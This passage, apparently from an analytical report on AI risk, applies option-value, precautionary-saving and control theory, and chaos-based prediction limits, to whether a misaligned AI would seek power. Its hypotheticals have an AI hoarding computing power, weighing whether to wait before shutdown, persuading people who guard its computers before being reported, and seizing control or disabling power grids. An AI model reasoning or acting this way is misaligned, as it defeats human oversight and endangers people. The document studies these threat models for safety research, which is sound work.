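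This reply saves the theorem but makes it less useful for predicting what an AI system would do around people. A system that probed a network to learn whether anyone was monitoring it might alert an engineer who hadn't been paying attention. The probe would then have a downside and change the fact it was meant to discover. Even where the theorem applies, it sets no minimum on the value of information, which may be too small to justify any effort.

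### Irreversible choices

A related result concerns actions that the agent cannot undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. They concluded that the case for leaving the land alone now is stronger if people will know more later. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

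Suppose that developing some land brings a gain of 2 this year and, from next year on, either a further gain of 10 or a loss of 10, with equal probability. Developing now is worth 2 on average. If the owner will learn next year which outcome applies, waiting is worth 5, because the owner can then develop only in the good case. If the owner will learn nothing, waiting is worth 0 and developing now is better. Developing now is also better if the owner will learn the outcome and can undo the development, since it is then worth 2 + 5 = 7. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD accordingly allows for this benefit of waiting only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

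Where the information comes from also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If only development reveals the consequences, waiting is worth nothing, but developing a tenth of the land brings 0.2 this year and reveals whether to develop the rest. This trial is worth 4.7 on average if all gains and losses are proportional to the area. An agent that learns only by acting may therefore have a reason to take small irreversible steps.

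The example treats the decision about the rest of the land as all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the level of development can vary continuously. Acquiring resources is also usually a matter of degree, so it is unwise to assume that an agent will simply wait or act.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to firms, and Fisher's (1997) *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* discusses how the two approaches are related. A firm that can postpone an investment holds a real option, which resembles a financial option. Suppose a plant costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal probability. Building it now brings an average profit of 10. Waiting a year to find out its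 value brings an average profit of 30, or 27 if the delay reduces the value of profits by a tenth. If the plant would be worth either 120 or 100, building now still brings 10, but waiting brings only 9 with the same reduction. The plant's average value is the same in both cases, so the greater uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile in the first. Even then, waiting is better only if the firm could not recover the cost of the plant after building it and the chance of losing the opportunity during the year is below about 63 percent.

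Decision-makers may also be uncertain about what they will want in the future. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that, under certain conditions, the option value created by this uncertainty is equivalent to a lower discount rate on future benefits. The random jumps discussed earlier had the opposite effect. An AI system told to do whatever its users will want next year might therefore have more use for general-purpose resources than one whose task is already fixed.

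These results have opposing implications for AI risk. An agent that expects to learn more has a reason to keep its money and its options, but also a reason to put off anything it can't undo. An attempt to take control from people would probably be irreversible whether it succeeded or failed, and getting rid of people certainly would be. So option value favours holding resources but counts against an early bid for power. The more the agent expects people to shut it down or retrain it while it waits, the less reason it has to wait, because waiting might not preserve its options either.

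### How much to hold in reserve

People also save more when their future income is uncertain. Miles Kimball's 1990 paper *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* shows that this requires more than a dislike of risk. The benefit of an extra unit must also fall more and more slowly as the saver gets richer, which means that the utility function *u* has a positive third derivative. A possible shortfall then raises the value of saving by more than an equally large windfall lowers it. Kimball calls this motive prudence and measures its strength by −*u*‴/*u*″.

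Suppose an agent has 100 units this year and will receive another 100 next year. It values both years equally and earns no interest. If its utility each year is the square root of what it uses, it saves nothing. If a coin toss decides whether next year's income is 50 or 150, it saves about 9 units. An agent with quadratic utility (total benefit that rises and then falls along a parabola) also dislikes this gamble, but it still saves nothing because the third derivative of its utility function is zero. An agent that values every unit equally has no preference about when to use them, with or without the coin toss.

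This condition makes the result hard to apply to an AI system whose goal is unknown. The condition seems natural for a person, who may go hungry in a bad year, but there is no obvious reason why training should give an AI's goal the same shape.

Uncertainty about needs can reduce the amount an agent holds. Suppose the number of spare parts an agent will need is normally distributed with a mean of 100. Each part it holds costs 0.2 and is worth 1 if needed. The agent should keep adding parts until the chance of needing the next one falls to 20 percent, which means holding about 108 parts if the standard deviation is 10 and about 125 if it is 30. If each part costs 0.8 instead, the agent should stop when the chance falls to 80 percent, at about 92 and 75 parts respectively. Greater uncertainty therefore leads the agent to hold more parts when they are cheap relative to their value and fewer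 when they are expensive. The agent wants a limited supply in both cases, so a need for reserves does not imply a need to control everything.

Reserves may also disappear. Suppose a stock of resources grows by 5 percent each period but has a 3 percent chance of being lost entirely. On average, a unit kept for one period becomes 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185 units, so keeping it is better than using it now if later use counts as much as present use. At a 6 percent chance of loss, the average is 0.987 units, and the agent should use the stock at once. The break-even chance of loss is about 4.8 percent.

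If the agent's utility is the square root of the final amount, a 3 percent chance of losing the stock already makes keeping it a mistake, because √1.05 × 0.97 is about 0.994, which is less than 1. So although uncertain income made this agent save more, the risk to its savings makes it save less. If it spread the stock over enough places that face separate risks, it would almost certainly end up with close to 1.0185 units, and keeping the stock would again be worthwhile. But spreading the stock does not help if people shut the agent down, because it then loses the use of all its stores at once.

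### Acting through an unreliable instrument

So far the agent has been unsure what it will need or have, but it may also be unsure what its actions will do. The economist Brainard (1967) showed in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty differs from the best policy under certainty. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) sets out the simplest version of the problem, in which a policymaker has one instrument and wants to minimise the squared distance between an outcome and its target.

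Let *y* be the change the agent wants and *u* the strength of its action. Each unit of action changes the outcome by a random amount with mean *b* and standard deviation *s*. An independent disturbance with mean zero and variance *v* also affects the outcome. The expected squared miss is then

(*y* − *b* × *u*)² + *s*² × *u*² + *v*

The first part is the square of the average miss, and *s*² × *u*² is the variance that the action itself adds. The variance *v* of the additive noise does not depend on *u*, so it drops out when the agent looks for the best action. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives −2*b*(*y* − *b* × *u*) + 2*s*² × *u* = 0, and therefore

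*u* = *b* × *y* / (*b*² + *s*²)

If the agent knew the effect exactly, it would choose *u* = *y*/*b* and hit the target on average. If the standard deviation of the effect is half its mean, the agent should do only 80 percent of that. It should do half if the two are equal, and a fifth if the standard deviation is twice the mean. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* explains this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The agent accepts falling short on average because a stronger action would make the result too variable.

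*Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999) found the same pattern in a five-equation model of the British economy. More additive uncertainty did not change how strongly policymakers should respond to shocks, but more uncertainty about the effects of policy meant they should respond less strongly.

By analogy, an AI system that didn't know how people would react to its interference should interfere less, whereas storms and breakdowns it doesn't affect should make no difference to how much it interferes. This is one of the clearer ways unpredictability could weaken the pursuit claim. But this result depends on the squared penalty, which treats overshooting as being as bad as falling short. Suppose instead that an agent needs to reach at least *y*, and each unit of its action has a normally distributed effect with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Brainard's formula gives an action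 of 0.96 × *y*, but the agent would need an action of 1.67 × *y* to be about 98 percent sure of reaching *y*. Bostrom's paperclip maker, with its target of 32 clips, is closer to this agent than to a central bank. An agent that wants as much as possible also has no reason to reduce its action, as long as the action's average effect is positive.

Even with the squared penalty, uncertainty can give an agent a reason to acquire more instruments. Suppose the agent has two instruments with independent effects, each with the same *b* and *s*. Its best action is to set each instrument to *b* × *y* / (2*b*² + *s*²). When *b* and *s* are both 1, it sets each to a third of *y*, for a total of two-thirds, whereas with only one instrument it would set that one to half of *y*. Leaving aside additive noise, the second instrument reduces the expected squared miss from a half to a third of *y*². If the agent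 knew the effect of either instrument exactly, adding the other would not reduce the miss further.

Uncertainty about how the world changes on its own can also call for stronger action. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* extends Brainard's model to several periods and finds that forms of uncertainty other than doubt about the instrument may lead to more aggressive policy. Suppose an agent can reduce a problem of size *y* by *u*, with a penalty of *u*². The remaining problem is then multiplied by a random factor *g* and causes harm equal to the square of its final size. The best action is *u* = E[*g*²] × *y* / (E[*g*²] + 1). If *g* is certain to be 1, the agent removes half of the problem. If *g* has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, then E[*g*²] is 2 and the agent removes two-thirds, because a problem left alone might become very large.

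Other people's reactions also complicate the advice. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, accept Brainard's principle as good advice for policymakers in general but argue that it biases a central bank towards too much caution. An AI system whose behaviour people anticipated might face a similar problem, though the analogy is loose.

### When uncertainty rules out lasting control

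Brainard's agent acts once. If it has to act again and again on something that would otherwise grow, its errors may accumulate. After the best action, the expected squared miss is *y*² × *s*²/(*b*² + *s*²), apart from additive noise. Suppose that whatever is left grows by a known factor *a* before the agent can act again. The expected squared deviation then shrinks over time only if

*a*² × *s*²/(*b*² + *s*²) < 1

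If the deviation doubles each period, the agent can contain it only when the standard deviation of the instrument's effect is less than about 58 percent of the mean effect. If the deviation grows by 10 percent each period, the standard deviation can be up to about 2.2 times the mean.

The engineers Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, found this kind of limit in a model where the growth factor is also random. In each period, the next state is *a* times the present state plus *b* times the action, plus noise, and chance draws *a* and *b* afresh every time. (Here *b* is the random effect itself instead of its mean.) The agent pays a cost that depends on the squares of the state and the action. The threshold depends on

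*m* = E[*a*²] − (E[*a* × *b*])² / E[*b*²]

If *m* is below 1, there is a best policy for an unlimited future. If *m* is above 1, every policy has an infinite expected cost in the long run. When *a* and *b* are uncorrelated, *m* is the variance of *a* plus the left side of the inequality above, with the mean of *a* in place of the known factor. So if the standard deviation of *a* is more than 1, the long-run expected cost is infinite however reliable the instrument is.

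Athans and colleagues assumed normally distributed effects, but the limit doesn't depend on this. Gattami (2014), in *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise*, derived a condition that uses only the variances and applies to a broader class of systems. Unreliable measurements can impose a similar limit. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* analyzes an agent whose actions work perfectly but whose measurements of the state are randomly distorted. The paper proves that if the system grows fast enough, no strategy, linear or non-linear, can keep it stable.

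These limits depend on how far ahead the agent plans and whether it discounts future costs. Without discounting, a best policy exists for any fixed number of periods, although its cost grows exponentially with that number once *m* is above 1. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977) found in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* that an agent that discounts future costs has a best policy for an unlimited future as long as *m* is below 1 divided by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 1.11. When *m* is between 1 and 1.11, the agent has a best policy, but the expected squared deviation still grows without limit. Such an agent might therefore reasonably try to control something it will fail to control in the long run, and the attempt could still harm people who are in the way.

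The threshold also depends on what counts as control, and an agent that demands certainty can contain much less growth over the long run than one that accepts good odds. Suppose a state shrinks to a tenth of its size nine times out of ten and quadruples the rest of the time. It will usually dwindle to almost nothing, but its expected square grows by about 61 percent per period because rare runs of bad luck produce enormous deviations. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) calculates limits for a range of standards. If an instrument's effect is equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times what the agent intends, the agent can keep the expected squared deviation bounded even when the deviation would otherwise multiply by up to about 3.6 each period. To guarantee that the deviation itself stays within a fixed bound, the agent can tolerate multiplication by only up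 to 2. If the instrument might have no effect or backfire, the agent can't guarantee that it will contain any growth.

In the model of Athans and colleagues, the agent can't see *a* and *b* before it acts, and it can't learn them from experience because they change every period. If it could see them in advance, it could choose *u* = −(*a*/*b*) × state whenever *b* was not zero and cancel the deviation completely, apart from additive noise. Someone trying to hold down a political opposition that grows whenever it is left alone might be in either position. More resources would eventually stop helping if the opposition's members reacted differently every time, but a capable system could learn their reactions if they were regular.

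### Agents whose goals are unknown

Good's theorem holds for every utility function, and so does the reason for keeping an option open when the agent gives up nothing by doing so and may learn something useful. The results on saving, weaker action and the uncertainty threshold assume that outcomes are amounts of something, and they depend on how the agent's utility changes with the amount. Using them therefore requires knowing or assuming something about the agent's goal. The outcomes in Tarsney's model are not amounts, so third derivatives and squared misses are not defined for them.

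The pump and generator example avoids this difficulty if its payoffs are chances of success. Suppose that keeping the money gives an 80 percent chance of success when the signal is right, and that the agent loses the money with probability *q* before the signal arrives. Staying flexible is then better when

0.8 × *a* × (1 − *q*) > *p*

With *p* = 0.5 and a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, this holds as long as *q* is below about 31 percent. It holds for any agent that prefers success to failure, because with only two outcomes the shape of the agent's utility function makes no difference. The shape does matter if the 0.8 is instead an amount, such as 80 percent as many machine parts. With no risk of loss, an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of parts would need a signal that was right only 56 percent of the time, instead of 62.5 percent, to prefer flexibility.

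Real resources also have fewer uses than money does in an example. Tarsney concedes that treating such resources as useful for any end involves "quite a bit of idealization". Computing power is of little use to an agent that turns out to need a spare part or someone's permission. Holding it may also be risky. If people found an AI system hoarding computing power it had no stated use for, they might well take the computing power away, which would raise *q*, and they might also shut the system down. For a system that foresaw this, the ability to ask people for what it needs as needs arise could be a better reserve.

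## Whether chaos limits what a very capable AI could achieve

The agents in the last section mostly took the unpredictability of their worlds as given. A more capable agent could reduce it by measuring more precisely and computing further ahead. Chaos is the best reason to think that unpredictability could also hold back very capable agents, because errors in a chaotic system grow so fast that even an enormous improvement in measurement extends a forecast only slightly. Some writers infer that a very capable AI would have a smaller advantage over people than its intelligence suggests, and that a takeover is therefore less likely to succeed.

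### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The fivefold growth of errors in pinball comes from Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 calculation for AI Impacts. In his setup, three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The ball follows a simple rule of motion, leaving each disk at the same angle at which it arrived.

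Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the edge faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this difference. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least *d* × 2*L*/*R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the distance between them by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5, and *N* bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ.

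An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across. If the ball's starting position is off by that much and each bounce multiplies the error by 5, then after 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. A ball that should have hit the middle of a disk might then miss it entirely. More precise aim would not help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that making the ball's position more certain would make its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

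The same formula shows what better measurement is worth. If *D* is the largest error the player can tolerate, the number of bounces the player can predict is

*N* = log(*D*/*d*) / log 5

Measuring the ball's position ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 1.4 bounces, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends it by 4.3. Suppose a person can measure the position to a thousandth of a millimetre and a machine can measure it to a millionth. If both can tolerate an error of 2 cm, the person can predict six bounces and the machine ten. The machine's better measurements therefore help only with shots of seven to ten bounces, since both can plan shorter shots and neither can plan longer ones.

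How much this matters depends on how fast errors grow compared with the length of the plan. If errors grew by 1 percent per step instead of fivefold, measuring a thousand times more precisely would let us predict almost 700 steps further. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic too, but AI Impacts thinks errors there probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so that chaos wouldn't restrict any prediction we care about.

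The pinball example comes from a larger project on chaos that Heninger and Johnson introduce in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics, and ask what it could not do. They accept that some features of chaotic systems can still be predicted. Where the statistics of the motion stay predictable, a superintelligence might be better than we are at working them out. Even where the statistics change chaotically or depend on how the system starts, some regularities may survive, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies.

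### Weather as a test case

People have probably worked harder at forecasting the weather than at forecasting any other chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson say that beyond about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than looking up what the weather has usually been like at that place. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks, even with much better measurements than we have now.

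The fixed limit comes from a stronger kind of chaos than the pinball's. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors in the atmosphere grow faster the smaller their scale, and spread from small eddies to large weather systems. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from the scale of a storm to the scale of a continent, two days to reach the scale of a storm from the next scale down, and half as long at each smaller scale. An error that starts at the smallest scale still reaches the continent within 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days. No improvement in measurement could therefore extend the forecast beyond eight days, whereas in pinball better measurement always adds some predictable bounces until quantum effects intervene.

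Estimates of how far ahead weather could be forecast vary. A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the errors in today's starting data tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, put the limit about a week beyond the range of current forecasts.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged these estimates. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020 and compared the results with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the model to find small changes to each starting state that would have improved the forecast. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimating that state, but they reduced the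 ten-day forecast error by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases that they adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

This method uses the later weather to choose the starting state, so it can't be used to forecast. Vonich and Hakim say only that such starting states exist, and that nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. The changes to the starting state may also have made up for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

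Their later work weakens the case for a longer limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87 percent. Once the weather is known, adjusting either the starting state or the model can apparently produce a close match, so a close match is poor evidence that better measurements would have made the forecast possible. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer limit.

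AI weather models are also a doubtful guide to how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tests four recent models and finds that they largely miss the rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that this omission might be realistic, if small disturbances affect large weather systems only weakly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace it to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. A model trained on such data learns how these motions affect larger ones on average but never represents them individually, so errors cannot spread from them.

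The omission seems to make forecasts better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, and its errors grew faster, more like those in the real atmosphere. They also cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would need about 10³⁰ years of data. Current AI models need about 40 years and outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. The old estimate assumed a method that looked for past weather resembling today's, so its limit need not apply to other methods.

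Another way to forecast further ahead is to predict less detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather, ignoring details that nobody could predict weeks ahead. It performs about as well as the leading European physics-based forecasting system, and better on several measures at five to six weeks. Such forecasts can help an agent that needs to know whether next month will be wetter than usual, but not one whose plan requires a dry afternoon on a particular date five weeks away.

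### Predicting and manipulating people

Heninger and Johnson also apply chaos theory to the human brain, with much less confidence. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. AI Impacts reports that when they are chaotic, errors typically grow appreciably in less than a second. If this chaos amplifies microscopic disturbances enough to affect behaviour, even a nearly perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. It is unclear whether this happens, because disturbances at one scale may average out at the next, and chaos can rarely be distinguished from noise in recordings of whole-brain activity.

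This would rule out one imagined method of manipulation, in which a superintelligence tries thousands of sentences on a simulated copy of a person and then says the one that worked best. AI Impacts suggests that the best available predictions of people might come from rules of thumb, such as imagining oneself in the other person's place, rather than from simulating every neuron. Historical records similarly predict the weather a month ahead better than detailed simulations do. AI Impacts concludes that the limit on persuasion might be fairly low. It adds that an obvious check, which the page's author had not made, would be to see how well the most effective human brainwashing works.

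Some human behavior is clearly predictable. AI Impacts acknowledges this, noting that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or that the chaos may have stable statistics. A reader commenting on Heninger and Johnson's essay goes further and argues that people are easy to manipulate, since human manipulators do it all the time. They rely on common reactions to flattery, fear or debt and don't need to simulate anyone's neurons. A capable AI system could do the same.

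The protection that unpredictability gives people also depends on whom the AI system needs to persuade. If a message persuades one reader in a thousand, sending it to a million people will persuade about a thousand of them, and the sender doesn't need to know in advance which ones. But suppose the system needs help from one of the few people who guard its computers, and approaches them one at a time. If each approach has a 10 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance that the person reports it, the system has at most a one-in-three chance of succeeding before someone reports it. In this case, knowing in advance who would agree would help the system a great deal.

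The project also suggests that chaos could make artificial general intelligence harder to build by making brains harder to emulate. This matters less than it once might have, since AI systems have become very capable without brain emulation. Another commenter on the essay argues that a random number generator could perform any useful function that chaos performs in the brain.

### From limited forecasts to a limited advantage

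In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the limits of prediction to argue against an AI takeover. They accept that AI systems will surpass people at many tasks whose results can be evaluated soon afterward, such as writing software or designing a bridge. They doubt that AI will have as large an advantage in planning strategies that take years and involve many people. They argue that being a better forecaster helps less the further ahead one tries to predict, until even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb.

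This matters because an AI system that wanted to take over would face people with AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If foresight over several years is of little use, they see no reason to expect the AI-run firm to win easily. In their view, a takeover would require AI systems that have long-term goals and are also much more powerful, in several important fields, than systems that only do short tasks. Otherwise, people could use the short-task systems to defend themselves.

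Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used the cognitive tests Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored 7.4 on average, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Economists scored 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Members of parliament scored 6.4 and mayors 6.2, while chief executives scored between 5.8 and 6.7 depending on the size of the company. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information well were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, which they do not.

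These figures support the argument only weakly. Medical schools select students for their performance in exams, while voters and company boards also look for other things. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in those with at least 250. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as having a longer horizon, so this part of their table counts against the argument. Differences of about one standard deviation between groups of people are also poor evidence about a system far outside the human range.

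Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, also thinks the argument needs changing. It should consider how chaotic the system is as well as how far ahead one looks. Performing as well as possible in a chaotic system can still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use, but each further increase in intelligence helps less. If leaders also need charisma, and the cleverest candidates are not always the most charismatic, that would explain the Swedish scores. Heninger finds it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. Many things that people do badly don't seem to be inherently unpredictable, and some intelligence helps even where there is chaos. This seems fair, because diminishing benefits can still add up to a large advantage.

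Barak and Edelman have a separate argument about training. A system rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions will rarely receive a reward to learn from if each action may lead to a dead end. With a 10 percent chance of a dead end at each step, only about one attempt in 200 would reach the fiftieth step. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks, and argue that such training gives a system no particular reason to develop a long-term goal. But developers can reward progress along the way, and have since extended reinforcement learning far beyond the games where it had worked in 2022. If the argument is right, power-seeking would be limited because people build systems without long-term goals, not because the systems' plans fail.

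Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its environment, and think people can keep increasingly capable systems from gaining much power. They expect many real tasks to have a high "irreducible error" from randomness in the world itself, and think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI will be much easier to control.

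One could test the prediction about forecasting by giving AI systems and teams of trained forecasters the same questions and comparing their scores. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose each event in a series has a 70 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent every time and gets an average score of 0.21, which nobody can improve on without knowing more about the individual events. A forecaster who always says 60 percent gets 0.22. The two might look almost equally good because most of the error is irreducible.

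The difference could still be worth a lot to an agent that acts on it repeatedly. If a betting market priced each event at 60 percent, an agent that knew the true chance could stake a quarter of its money each time. After 100 independent bets, it would typically have nearly nine times as much money as it started with. In practice the market would react to such bets and reduce the gain. But a small advantage in accuracy could still produce a large advantage in resources, so AI might outcompete people even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the scores.

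Small advantages add up only if the agent survives its losses. An agent with a 55 percent chance of winning each independent round has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and is almost certain to win most of 1,001. If a single loss leads people to shut it down, its chance of surviving ten rounds is about 0.25 percent. A trading system could exploit a small advantage over years, while a system that openly fought people for control might not get a second chance. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore more convincing for open conflict than for a slow accumulation of wealth or influence.

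### Plans that work without a forecast

One reply to all these arguments is that they would also rule out ambitious plans that people have already carried out. People live in the same chaotic world as any AI system, and they have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica. This reply works against anyone who thinks chaos makes a takeover impossible, but Barak and Edelman claim only that an AI system's *advantage* would be limited. To support that claim, they need to show that people with AI tools have already found most of what is predictable and useful in the world. The history of technology suggests that people have not. Barak and Edelman themselves note that economic output has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, although human brains have hardly changed. They credit this growth to shared knowledge and tools, but it also shows how many useful regularities earlier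 people had missed.

A capable planner can also avoid the steps it cannot predict. AI Impacts concedes that professional pinball players score this way, by catching the ball with a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay makes the same point about AI, arguing that a well-behaved system asked for plans to solve a problem would come up with ones that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Suppose one plan has three steps that each work half the time, and another has ten steps that each work 98 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the first plan succeeds 12.5 percent of the time and the second about 82 percent.

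Chaos is therefore a good objection to some stories of a takeover but not to others. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI system says something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice with somebody else, starting a chain of events that leads to the construction of deadly nanofactories. No intelligence could predict such a chain, but AI Impacts adds that few people base their worries on such stories. Barak and Edelman would have to show that every promising plan contains a step like this because, as a commenter on their essay points out, an AI system needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage.

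Whether a reliable enough plan exists depends on the goal. A planner can avoid the chaotic part of a pinball board because it can score points elsewhere. An AI system that needs to gain control over people may be unable to avoid their reactions unless it acts before they can react or makes their choices irrelevant. Making the surroundings less chaotic, an instrumental goal discussed in an earlier section, might also help, but people could notice that too.

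Feedback can control even a chaotic system, much as a thermostat can keep a room warm without a weather forecast. If a machine could measure the pinball's position to a tenth of a millimetre between bounces and nudge the ball back onto its intended path, the remaining error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, where the machine would correct it again. It could keep the ball on its path indefinitely, while a player who planned every bounce in advance would need a starting position accurate to the width of an atom to get through twelve. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so the machine needs only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of new information per bounce. AI Impacts mentions cloud seeding as a way to partially control the weather, and says it would need daily adjustments because errors grow there too.

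The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to forecast can also make it easy to steer, since a small push in the right place eventually has a large effect. Another comment under Heninger and Johnson's essay proposes calling such systems "steerable". But the agent must know where to push and be able to push again. A reply to the comment points out that an agent cut off from a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Cutting off an AI system's access could therefore disrupt a plan that needs constant correction. Under the uncertainty threshold principle, feedback would also fail if the effects of the agent's own actions were too unpredictable.

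An agent can sometimes make a system predictable without measuring it. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can move chaotically when it swings freely, but rapidly vibrating its pivot up and down can hold it upright. For a single pendulum 10 cm long, about 22 vibrations a second are enough if the pivot moves 1 cm above and below its resting point. The vibration stops small disturbances from growing. Similarly, people can build a canal instead of forecasting where a river will flow.

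Speed matters for feedback because a fast controller can correct an error before it grows. Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed an advantage in only a few real tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, for which people can build narrow automated tools while remaining in charge. This answer is reasonable when people have time to build the tool beforehand, but less reassuring if an AI system can choose the time and place of a conflict. People can also use fast tools to defend themselves, and they can make their own choices at random, which the system could not foresee however fast it was. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggests this defence and adds that small interventions achieve little against opponents who keep correcting for them.

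### What chaos changes in the argument

Chaos mainly affects whether an attempt to gain power would succeed. It hardly affects the value claim, which doesn't depend on the chance of success. It does reduce the value of resources an agent would use only for forecasting. If each tenfold increase in precision takes ten times the resources of the last and extends the forecast by only 1.4 bounces, the agent will soon have better uses for its resources.

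The pursuit claim depends on what the agent believes about its chances. The factory system could turn its 100 parts into 300 or none by trying to take over the neighbouring factory, so it should try only if its chance of success is above one in three. Suppose chaos reduces the true chance to 20 percent, but the system believes it is 50 percent. The system will try, and on average it will make 60 parts instead of the 100 it would have made by leaving the other factory alone. Chaos can therefore deter an agent only if the agent recognizes that chaos lowers its chance of success.

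Leaving things alone may also have unpredictable results. If there were a 60 percent chance that the owners would shut the factory system down before it made anything, carrying on as usual would be worth only 40 parts on average. An attempt with a 20 percent chance of success would then be worth making, even for a system with accurate beliefs. To show that chaos would deter a takeover, one therefore has to compare that gamble with the agent's other options, which are subject to the same chaos.

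In Carlsmith's version of the argument, the limits chaos places on an AI's abilities matter less to whether misaligned agents will seek power than to whether the problem will grow until people have lost all control. A failed attempt to take control could still do great harm. An AI system that disabled power grids to stop people from resisting might kill a great many of them, even if it could neither predict nor control what happened next.

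## Choosing without firm probabilities

The factory system in the last section attacked its neighbour because it wrongly believed it had an even chance of success. A better-informed system might face deep uncertainty and have no definite belief about its chances. In that case, expected utility alone can't determine what it should do.

### One choice, two forecasts

A set of probability functions can represent such a state of belief. Each function gives a definite probability to everything the agent cares about. The agent keeps every function that fits its evidence and does not choose between them.

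In an invented case, an AI system has a project that will either succeed or fail. It can seize control of its surroundings first, or refrain. Its evidence fits two forecasts of how people will behave. On the lax forecast, people rarely interfere with the system and respond slowly to threats. On the alert forecast, they interfere more often and usually defeat attempts to seize control. The project's chances of success are:

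| | Lax forecast | Alert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Seize control | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Refrain | 0.6 | 0.4 |

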